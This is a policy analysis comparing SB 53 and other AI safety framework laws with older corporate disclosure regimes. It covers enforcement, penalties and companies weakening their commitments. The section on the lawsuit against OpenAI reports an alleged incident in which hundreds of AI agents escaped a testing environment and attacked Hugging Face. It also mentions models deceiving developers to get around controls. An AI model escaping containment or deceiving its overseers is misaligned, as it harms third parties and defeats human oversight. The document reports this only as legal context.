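Developers choose their own thresholds, tests and safeguards. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for California lawmakers, acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". One developer might promise a named outside organization six weeks to examine every major model before release, while another might write that it consults external experts where appropriate. Both have addressed outside testing, and the statute gives no clear basis for preferring the first answer. A developer whose document left out the topic altogether would be at greater risk of a penalty, which the state can seek from a company that fails to publish a "compliant document".

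### Following the framework and changing it

A large developer must publish and follow its framework, but it can change its commitments. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't need anyone's approval for the change, and the statute sets no standard for the justification.

Suppose the developer that promised six weeks of outside testing decides it can spare only two. If it changes its framework before releasing the model, it seems to have complied, even if it doesn't publish the revised framework for another 30 days. If it releases the model first and changes the framework afterward, it has broken its own rules. The order matters legally, although the public may see the same document on the same day either way.

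Outsiders can check some promises against the transparency report that a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. The company can include this information in the technical document it already publishes with a model.

The public sees much less about models that a company uses only internally. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

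Under SB 53, developers can redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't require them to send that version to the state, so in most cases nobody outside the company will check whether a redaction was necessary.

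### Misleading statements and the good-faith exception

SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to statements in the framework itself, so both can apply to an interview or a blog post.

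Both bans exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose a developer says its model can't give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and someone later shows that it can. The exception should protect the developer if it had tested the model thoroughly and believed the results. A chief executive who sincerely believed the same thing without any testing would have acted in good faith but probably not reasonably. The statute doesn't specify whether the developer has to prove that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, or the state has to prove that it wasn't.

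The exception covers only statements. If a developer's framework promises six weeks of testing and the developer mistakenly releases a model after five, it has still failed to comply, even if the mistake was honest. The statute has no good-faith defense for a broken promise, though a court could consider the mistake when setting the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. Developers are therefore safer making a reasonable claim about a model's risks than an exact promise about their own procedures.

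### Penalties and how the state finds out

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which can be a missing or noncompliant document, a misleading statement, a failure to report an incident or a failure to follow the framework. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and the share is far smaller for the largest developers. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so a company that missed a promised monthly check for a year might have committed one violation or twelve.

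SB 53's penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under SB 53 itself.

Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. The law doesn't provide for routine inspections, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. To encourage tips, SB 53 allows employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents to report violations to the attorney general, and it bars developers from retaliating against those who had reasonable cause. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates. These employees are well placed to notice a broken promise, but only if the promise is clear enough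 for them to tell whether the developer kept it.

### What lawmakers removed

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to get outside audits and to be able to shut their models down. It would have banned them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer whose model caused certain kinds of harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it.

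SB 53 was narrower from the start, and lawmakers narrowed it further in September 2025. According to the committee's analysis, the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

| | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
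| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Misleading statements | No good-faith exception | Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |

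Losing the audits probably affects the quality of frameworks most. A lower penalty makes it cheaper to break a promise, but without an audit the state may never learn that a company broke one.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A March 2026 amendment brought it closer to California's law by adopting the same $500 million revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

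The main difference is that New York will have a dedicated regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and enforce parts of it, alongside the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The office will also be able to write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). California gave no agency a general power to write rules about what frameworks contain. Its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The New York office might therefore be able to set how specific a developer's answers must be, depending on how far its power extends.

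Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has the same two penalty levels as New York's law. Latham & Watkins notes that only the Illinois attorney general can enforce it. Its most important addition is a yearly independent audit of each large developer, beginning in 2028. According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will also receive the results.

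Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as covering compliance with the act's framework requirements. If a framework promises outside testers six weeks, the auditor should be able to find out whether the developer gave them that time. But if the framework promises only to consult experts "where appropriate", the auditor will have little to test. The audit makes specific promises riskier to break but does little to require them, unless auditors or the attorney general decide that a vague framework doesn't meet the act's requirements.

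### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, based on factors such as how many people and businesses use it.

The AI Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. In the American states, a developer's safety duties come largely from its own framework. A developer could comply with SB 53 by faithfully following a weak framework, but it might still violate the AI Act if it had done too little about a serious risk.

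Most of the detail about frameworks is in the safety and security chapter of a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show another way that it meets its legal duties. Signatories agree to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and to give the Commission's AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming it. They publish a summarized version only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office therefore sees more of a framework than California's regulator does, though the public may see less.

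The Commission can ask for documents, test a model, require a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
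| Computing threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Outside check on compliance | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit | Commission can review documents and test models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and new state office | Attorney general | European Commission |

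### How detailed a framework should be

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed the bill. The framework is designed to align with the three states' requirements. Anthropic also has a framework written with these laws in mind.

California hasn't settled how much these documents have to contain. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces early in implementation. It argues that SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify what they claim. This is a sensible division of labor, since the companies know most about their models, but a vague claim gives the government very little to verify.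 (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the Office of Emergency Services.)

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, is also fairly positive about the state laws. In its October 2026 comparison, *Regulating the Frontier*, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. He has a point, since if lawmakers had written a particular test into SB 53 in 2025, all new models might pass it by now, or all might fail it. But a law could let developers choose their own tests and still require them to name those tests and the results that would stop a release.

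### The lawsuit against OpenAI

By late November 2026, California didn't appear to have brought a case primarily to enforce SB 53. The closest was a suit that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI on November 16. It concerns a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days.

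The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices, so the state could still try to use a violation of SB 53 in the case. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place.

Bonta had practical reasons to choose broader laws than SB 53. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53's penalty section provides only for civil penalties. He also alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. That allegation might fit SB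 53's ban on misleading statements, but the state would have to connect the assurances to catastrophic risk or OpenAI's framework and deal with the good-faith exception.

It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the July attack under SB 53 either, because lawyers could dispute whether it was a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

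OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and no court has ruled on the allegations. The state has already had difficulty getting information from OpenAI. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that Bonta served a subpoena in September. In the complaint, he says the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

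### California's November proposals

Two days after Bonta sued, Newsom presented 85 pages of recommendations for changing the state's AI safety laws. Random Lengths News reports that under these recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards for developers, and independent organizations would test models during training, development and deployment. A developer would no longer be able to comply by writing a weak framework and following it.

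Under the plan, licensed verification organizations would turn the standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This partly answers Bailey's concern, since auditors could update a test faster than lawmakers could amend a statute. It also makes the system depend on auditors being willing to displease the companies they assess. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations suggest that the state could assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them, and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence.

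Some of the proposals would restore what lawmakers removed in 2025. The plan would bring back independent checks and protect contractors and former employees who report problems. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), the reporting rules would cover losses of control like the one in July.

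Newsom's plan is strictest in an emergency. Officials could order a developer to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to comply in the meantime. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more advanced AI.

None of this is binding unless the legislature passes it. Lawmakers can introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

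## Which disclosure regimes AI framework laws most resemble

Newsom's plan would give California safety standards and independent tests. Until the legislature passes it, the state relies mainly on what developers write about themselves and whether they stick to it. Each part of that arrangement has a precedent in an older regime, but no single regime has them all. Companies write the text in every column of this table, so the comparison starts with the topics.

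| | US risk factors | US privacy policies | GDPR notices | UK governance statements | UK climate reports | California AI frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required topics | Material risks, which the company selects | Few, outside some industries | Detailed list | Any departure from the Code | 11 recommendations | Ten topics |
| Main liability | Omission and misstatement | Misstatement and adherence | Inadequate content | Missing explanation | Missing explanation | Adherence, misstatement and missing content |
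| Who can act | SEC and investors | FTC | Data-protection authorities | Financial regulator, and shareholders by voting | Financial regulator, and shareholders by voting | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | No fixed amount | Usually no fine for a first violation | 4% of revenue or €20 million | No fixed amount | No fixed amount | $1 million per violation |
| Main readers | Investors and their lawyers | Regulators, journalists and a few customers | Regulators, journalists and a few customers | Shareholders | Investors | Officials, researchers and employees |
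| Companies covered | Thousands | Most commercial websites | Most companies with European users | Hundreds | Hundreds | A handful |
| Outside review | SEC staff, at least every three years | Only if the FTC investigates | Only if a regulator investigates | FRC reads a sample | Regulators have read samples | None required |

The AI laws in New York, Illinois and the EU differ from California's mostly in the last few rows, because they all provide for closer oversight.

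### Promises that companies write for themselves

The duty to follow a self-written framework is closest to the FTC's enforcement of privacy promises. In both cases, the company chooses what to promise, a government agency decides whether the company broke its promise, and customers can't sue under the law the agency enforces.

SB 53 is stricter in some ways than the FTC's policing of privacy policies. California can seek a penalty for a first violation, while the FTC generally needs an earlier order. The FTC also has to show that a practice was likely to mislead consumers, but California only has to show that the developer didn't follow its framework. And a large developer can't avoid the law by publishing nothing, as a company without a privacy policy once could.

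The penalties are smaller, though. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, one maximum fine would be 0.005 percent of revenue under SB 53 and 4 percent, or $800 million, under the GDPR. Google's $22.5 million penalty in 2012 was about 0.06 percent of its revenue. California also has nothing like the FTC's long series of settlements, which gradually gave phrases such as "adequate security" a more exact meaning.

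If the parallel holds, developers will still make exact promises about things they control, such as publishing a report every six months. They will soften promises that could become very expensive, such as pausing until a safeguard works. They will also try to withdraw a promise before they break it, since SB 53 penalizes breaking a commitment but lets a developer change one if it publishes a justification.

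### Topics that the law chooses

SB 53's list of ten topics most resembles the GDPR's required contents for privacy policies. After the GDPR took effect, privacy policies grew longer and began to cover subjects that many companies had ignored, but they became only slightly more precise. AI safety frameworks will probably change in the same way. For example, a developer that had never described how it manages the risks of using its own models internally now has to write something about it.

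Under the GDPR, a European regulator can fine a company for an unclear privacy notice, but SB 53 has no rule against words like "may". The EU's AI rules resemble the GDPR more closely than SB 53 does because officials can read the unredacted framework and ask for more information.

One document can also serve several laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the company's framework under California law and its public summary under the EU's code of practice, and OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". Companies that adapted one privacy policy to several laws ended up with longer, more complex policies, so AI frameworks may also get longer as more states pass laws.

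### Why risk factors are a weaker match

Companies list remote risks in their annual reports partly because investors can sue after something goes wrong, and having warned of the risk may help the company's defense. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a developer has less to gain from listing every conceivable accident. It may still add caveats to its safety claims, because the law's ban on misleading statements covers those claims.

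The two kinds of text also have different readers. Investors want to know what could reduce a company's value. SB 53 is meant partly to give lawmakers evidence for future policy, as Singer and colleagues explain. A danger to the public that would cost the developer very little belongs in a framework, but it might not be material to shareholders.

The small number of filers should reduce copying. An inexperienced lawyer drafting one of several thousand risk sections can borrow from hundreds of competitors. AI developers have only about a dozen frameworks to borrow from, and researchers read all of them. But they can still share a source. Williams and Freund note that many developers modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and METR (2025) has published a public-domain template with example language, based mainly on the EU's code.

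Software would be a poor way to detect such copying. In their frameworks, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, both promise to seek outside advice on "capability and safeguards assessments". Lang and Stice-Lawrence counted four-word phrases like this one. If no other company used it, its share would be 2 out of 12, or 17 percent, far below their 60 percent cut-off. A cut-off low enough to catch it would count any phrase that two companies happened to share as boilerplate.

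### Justifications and goals

A developer that changes its framework is a little like a British company that departs from the Corporate Governance Code. Both must publish a reason, and no official has to approve it. The British evidence suggests that many developers' justifications will be generic. However, shareholders can at least compare a British company's arrangements with a standard that somebody else wrote, whereas a developer under SB 53 departs only from its own earlier text.

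Climate reports resemble AI safety frameworks because both contain plans for dangers that may be years away. Companies found it easier to describe their committees than to estimate their losses. AI developers may similarly write more about who approves a release than about how much risk they will accept, and they may also turn commitments into goals, which are harder to violate.

### What the parallels predict

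| Parallel | Length | Specificity | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC privacy cases | Little reason to add promises | Exact where the company controls the outcome | Withdraws promises before breaking them |
| GDPR | Longer, with all required topics covered | Little overall improvement | Rewrites close to legal deadlines |
| Risk factors | Grows, but less than annual reports did | Generic caveats around safety claims | Old text tends to stay |
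| UK governance statements | Little effect | General reasons for changes | Reuses old reasons |
| Climate reports | More about procedures than risk levels | Vague about difficult targets | Replaces commitments with goals |

The penalties in SB 53 also allow a more exact prediction about specificity. The maximum is $1 million whether a developer breaks a promise or publishes a document that doesn't meet the law's requirements. If both penalties are the same in the earlier model, and readers don't reward the company for being specific, it does better with a specific promise only if

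q > p × d,

where q is the chance that the state rejects a vague version, p is the chance that the company breaks the specific promise, and d is the chance that the state finds out.

Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of breaking a promise and the state has a 20 percent chance of discovering it. The developer will be specific if it sees more than a 2 percent chance that the state would reject vague wording. If an audit raises the chance of discovery to 90 percent, that threshold rises to 9 percent. The state might also count each broken promise as a separate violation but a vague document as only one, which would favor vagueness further.

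Nobody knows how large q is, and ZwillGen and the Assembly committee interpret the law's requirement for detail differently. California's first rejection of a vague framework could therefore change what other companies write more than a large fine for a broken promise would.

Readers may reward specificity more in AI safety frameworks than in privacy policies, since researchers, governments and employees read frameworks closely. But the same readers will notice if a company later withdraws a promise.

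### The dispute over candor

The early debate about SB 53 weighed the law's requirement to publish frameworks and risk summaries against the risk that its ban on misleading statements would discourage candor. An executive who says in an interview that a future model might help someone build a biological weapon gives the attorney general a statement to challenge, and could avoid that by changing the subject. The critics worry most about honest opinions that most experts reject, because officials might mistake an unpopular view for a false one.

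Supporters think that once a company has to discuss a risk in some detail, a penalty for making false statements in bad faith should make the discussion more honest. They also point out that AI companies already had reasons to avoid the subject, though a new reason can still matter.

Some companies deleted claims that Canada's greenwashing law had made legally risky, which supports the critics' concern about voluntary remarks. The supporters' argument depends on framework laws requiring detailed content. If a few general sentences about testing satisfy the law, a developer can comply without disclosing anything specific about its testing.

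The ban probably discourages reassurance more than warnings. Its exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith should protect most honest opinions about the future. An attorney general is also more likely to pursue a company that said its tests were safe than one that exaggerated the danger. Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on other laws, but it concerns allegedly false assurances. Lawmakers presumably intended to discourage unsupported reassurance.

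Anthropic doesn't appear to be disclosing less since the law took effect. In February 2026 it promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones, with its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them. It also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. But Anthropic is only one company, and it had endorsed SB 53, so others may react differently.

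Karnofsky's account of the pressure to find that models were below Anthropic's old thresholds suggests that exact commitments can also discourage candor, even when no court enforces them. Liability for failing to follow a framework could have the same effect on any conditional promise, since a company can avoid the duty by deciding that the condition hasn't been met.

### Clauses before and after the laws

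Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. This table summarizes two changes in the new version (3.0).

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic will hold back a model | It won't train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk acceptable | It will delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and it can't yet match them |
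| When a model's ability to do AI research triggers new duties | The model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | The model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| What Anthropic must do then | Explain how it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Pursue listed security and monitoring goals and publish a report; a "strong argument" for safety is mainly a recommendation to the industry |

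At first sight these changes fit the FTC parallel very well, since an expensive promise became conditional. Software that counts named entities could miss this weakening and score the new research threshold as more specific, because it mentions two periods of time and a range of dates, while the old one names only Anthropic. Yet reaching the threshold now triggers a weaker duty.

But SB 53 is unlikely to be the main cause, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. Fear of penalties would better explain a change to its separate Frontier Compliance Framework. When Anthropic published that framework in December 2025, it said the law would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their transparency practices. In February, Anthropic kept those practices and publicly explained why it was changing its promise about pausing.

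Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also said that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that no company could achieve some safeguards alone. For example, a RAND report described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

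Anthropic's central argument was that if it paused and others didn't, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, an explanation he finds oversimplified but not wrong. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its retreat as unavoidable, but its account matches the new text, which makes the remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors do.

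The old promise was also weaker than many readers thought. According to Williams and Freund, the first version had an exception for an "extreme emergency", and the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The new policy made that condition much more prominent. They argue that the change is better than retaining a promise the company wouldn't follow, but they also think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

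Developers were weakening their promises before California had a law. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* alleged that Anthropic may have dropped an early promise about its fourth level of safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The article later clarified that a marked-up document on Anthropic's website discussed the change.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is a clearer case. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. In the final version that August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of what it published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that the final version also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose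 cyber capabilities exceeded those thresholds.

xAI removed its thresholds before SB 53 became law. Lawmakers were already considering the bill, so xAI may have been withdrawing a promise before it had to keep it. A simpler explanation is that the thresholds had become inconvenient and xAI could remove them without giving a reason. SB 53 would now require a company to publish a justification for a material change like this, which is an improvement even if the justification is vague.

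The effect of liability may be easier to see when a developer keeps its legal framework separate from its voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) published its legal framework in May and said that its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. A developer can use this separation to limit its enforceable promises and put more ambitious ones in the voluntary policy. Anthropic gives a more ordinary reason for having two documents, which is that the laws define catastrophic risk differently from its own policy. Anyone comparing frameworks over time has to check which document the law requires the company to follow.

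Anthropic has also updated its voluntary policy far more often than most companies revise old risk factors. It published four versions between September 2023 and the end of 2025, then five more by July 2026. The April 2026 updates included substantive changes, according to Anthropic's change log. They gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. They also replaced a completed goal, launching security research projects, with more detailed goals for those projects.

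### How specific the frameworks were

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI did the most systematic scoring. They graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based largely on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored wording such as "we may consider" lower than "we will". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results.

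Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing answer to every criterion.

| | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
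| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The highest scores among developers partly support the climate parallel. At least some developers have detailed arrangements for oversight, but every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. However, the median scores for governance and risk analysis are almost the same, so the typical developer is vague about both rather than writing well about the easier topics.

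The companies were more definite about decisions than about letting outsiders check them. Nine of the 12 scored at least 50 percent for their rules on whether to release a model. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic committed to a roughly annual outside review but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42 promised yearly outside audits, but SaferAI had helped write its framework, which may have made the framework fit SaferAI's criteria better.

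Companies leading in AI capabilities scored higher than the others, though they might be expected to make the vaguest promises because they are closest to having to keep them. The five that the researchers consider leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) averaged about 25 percent, and the other seven averaged 15. Nelson and Pritchard similarly found that companies with more reason to fear lawsuits wrote better warnings when disclosure was voluntary. But the leading developers also have more staff working on safety, which could explain their higher scores.

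These scores mostly describe promises that companies made before the American laws took effect. The study's current version mentions Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite but scores the policy it replaced. The study used that older policy instead of the Frontier Compliance Framework because it was more comprehensive, which suggests that the document written for the law contained less. Scoring the frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for the laws with the same criteria would be a much better test of what the laws have done.

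The grades also give a company credit for promising a test, even if the test is poor or the company never runs it. In July 2025, for instance, xAI released Grok 4 without the report on the model's capabilities and testing that the company's framework had led readers to expect. SB 53 is meant to deal with that problem by requiring companies to follow their frameworks.

### When a developer lists its shares

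Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were already listed in the United States when they published their frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first ones as private companies. The SEC's general antifraud rule also applies to sales of private shares, but a listing gives a developer many more investors and a daily share price, which make class actions far more likely. Risk factors are a weak match for frameworks mainly because frameworks don't face private lawsuits, and that reason no longer holds once a developer is listed.

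The sums could also be much larger than SB 53's penalties. Suppose a listed developer worth $500 billion says that outside experts get six weeks to test every major model. After an accident, the public learns that the experts got only two, and the shares fall by 20 percent, which cuts the company's market value by $100 billion. Only people who traded while the statement was misleading could claim, but if they recovered a thousandth of the loss, they would receive $100 million, or 100 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

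Investors would find some cases harder to win than California would. Breaking a promise isn't necessarily lying, so investors would generally have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise or later misdescribed what it was doing. They would also have to show that the statement was material and that they lost money because of it. General statements about taking safety seriously would probably count as puffery, as Cigna's statements about compliance did. A detailed account of current testing would be more like JinkoSolar's description of its pollution controls, which investors could challenge.

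A stock market listing could therefore change how a company words its framework. "Outside experts test every model for six weeks" is a claim about current practice. If the company instead wrote "We plan to have outside experts test every model for six weeks," the statement would be about the future, and the safe harbor for forecasts might protect it if meaningful warnings were attached. A cautious securities lawyer might prefer this second version, followed by a list of reasons the tests might not happen.

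The safe harbor doesn't cover an initial public offering, where liability for omissions is also stricter. A developer preparing to go public would have good reason to check every promise in its framework before mentioning it in the prospectus. It would probably add a risk factor warning that it might fail to follow its framework. If it had already failed to do so, the warning could mislead investors in the same way as Funko's warning about excess inventory.

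Little evidence so far suggests that a stock market listing makes a company's framework vaguer. In Stelling and colleagues' scores, the five companies listed in the United States averaged about 19 percent, the same as the other seven. But those five earn most of their money from products other than AI, so a broken promise about AI testing might barely affect their share prices. Such a breach could matter much more to investors in a company that sells little besides AI.
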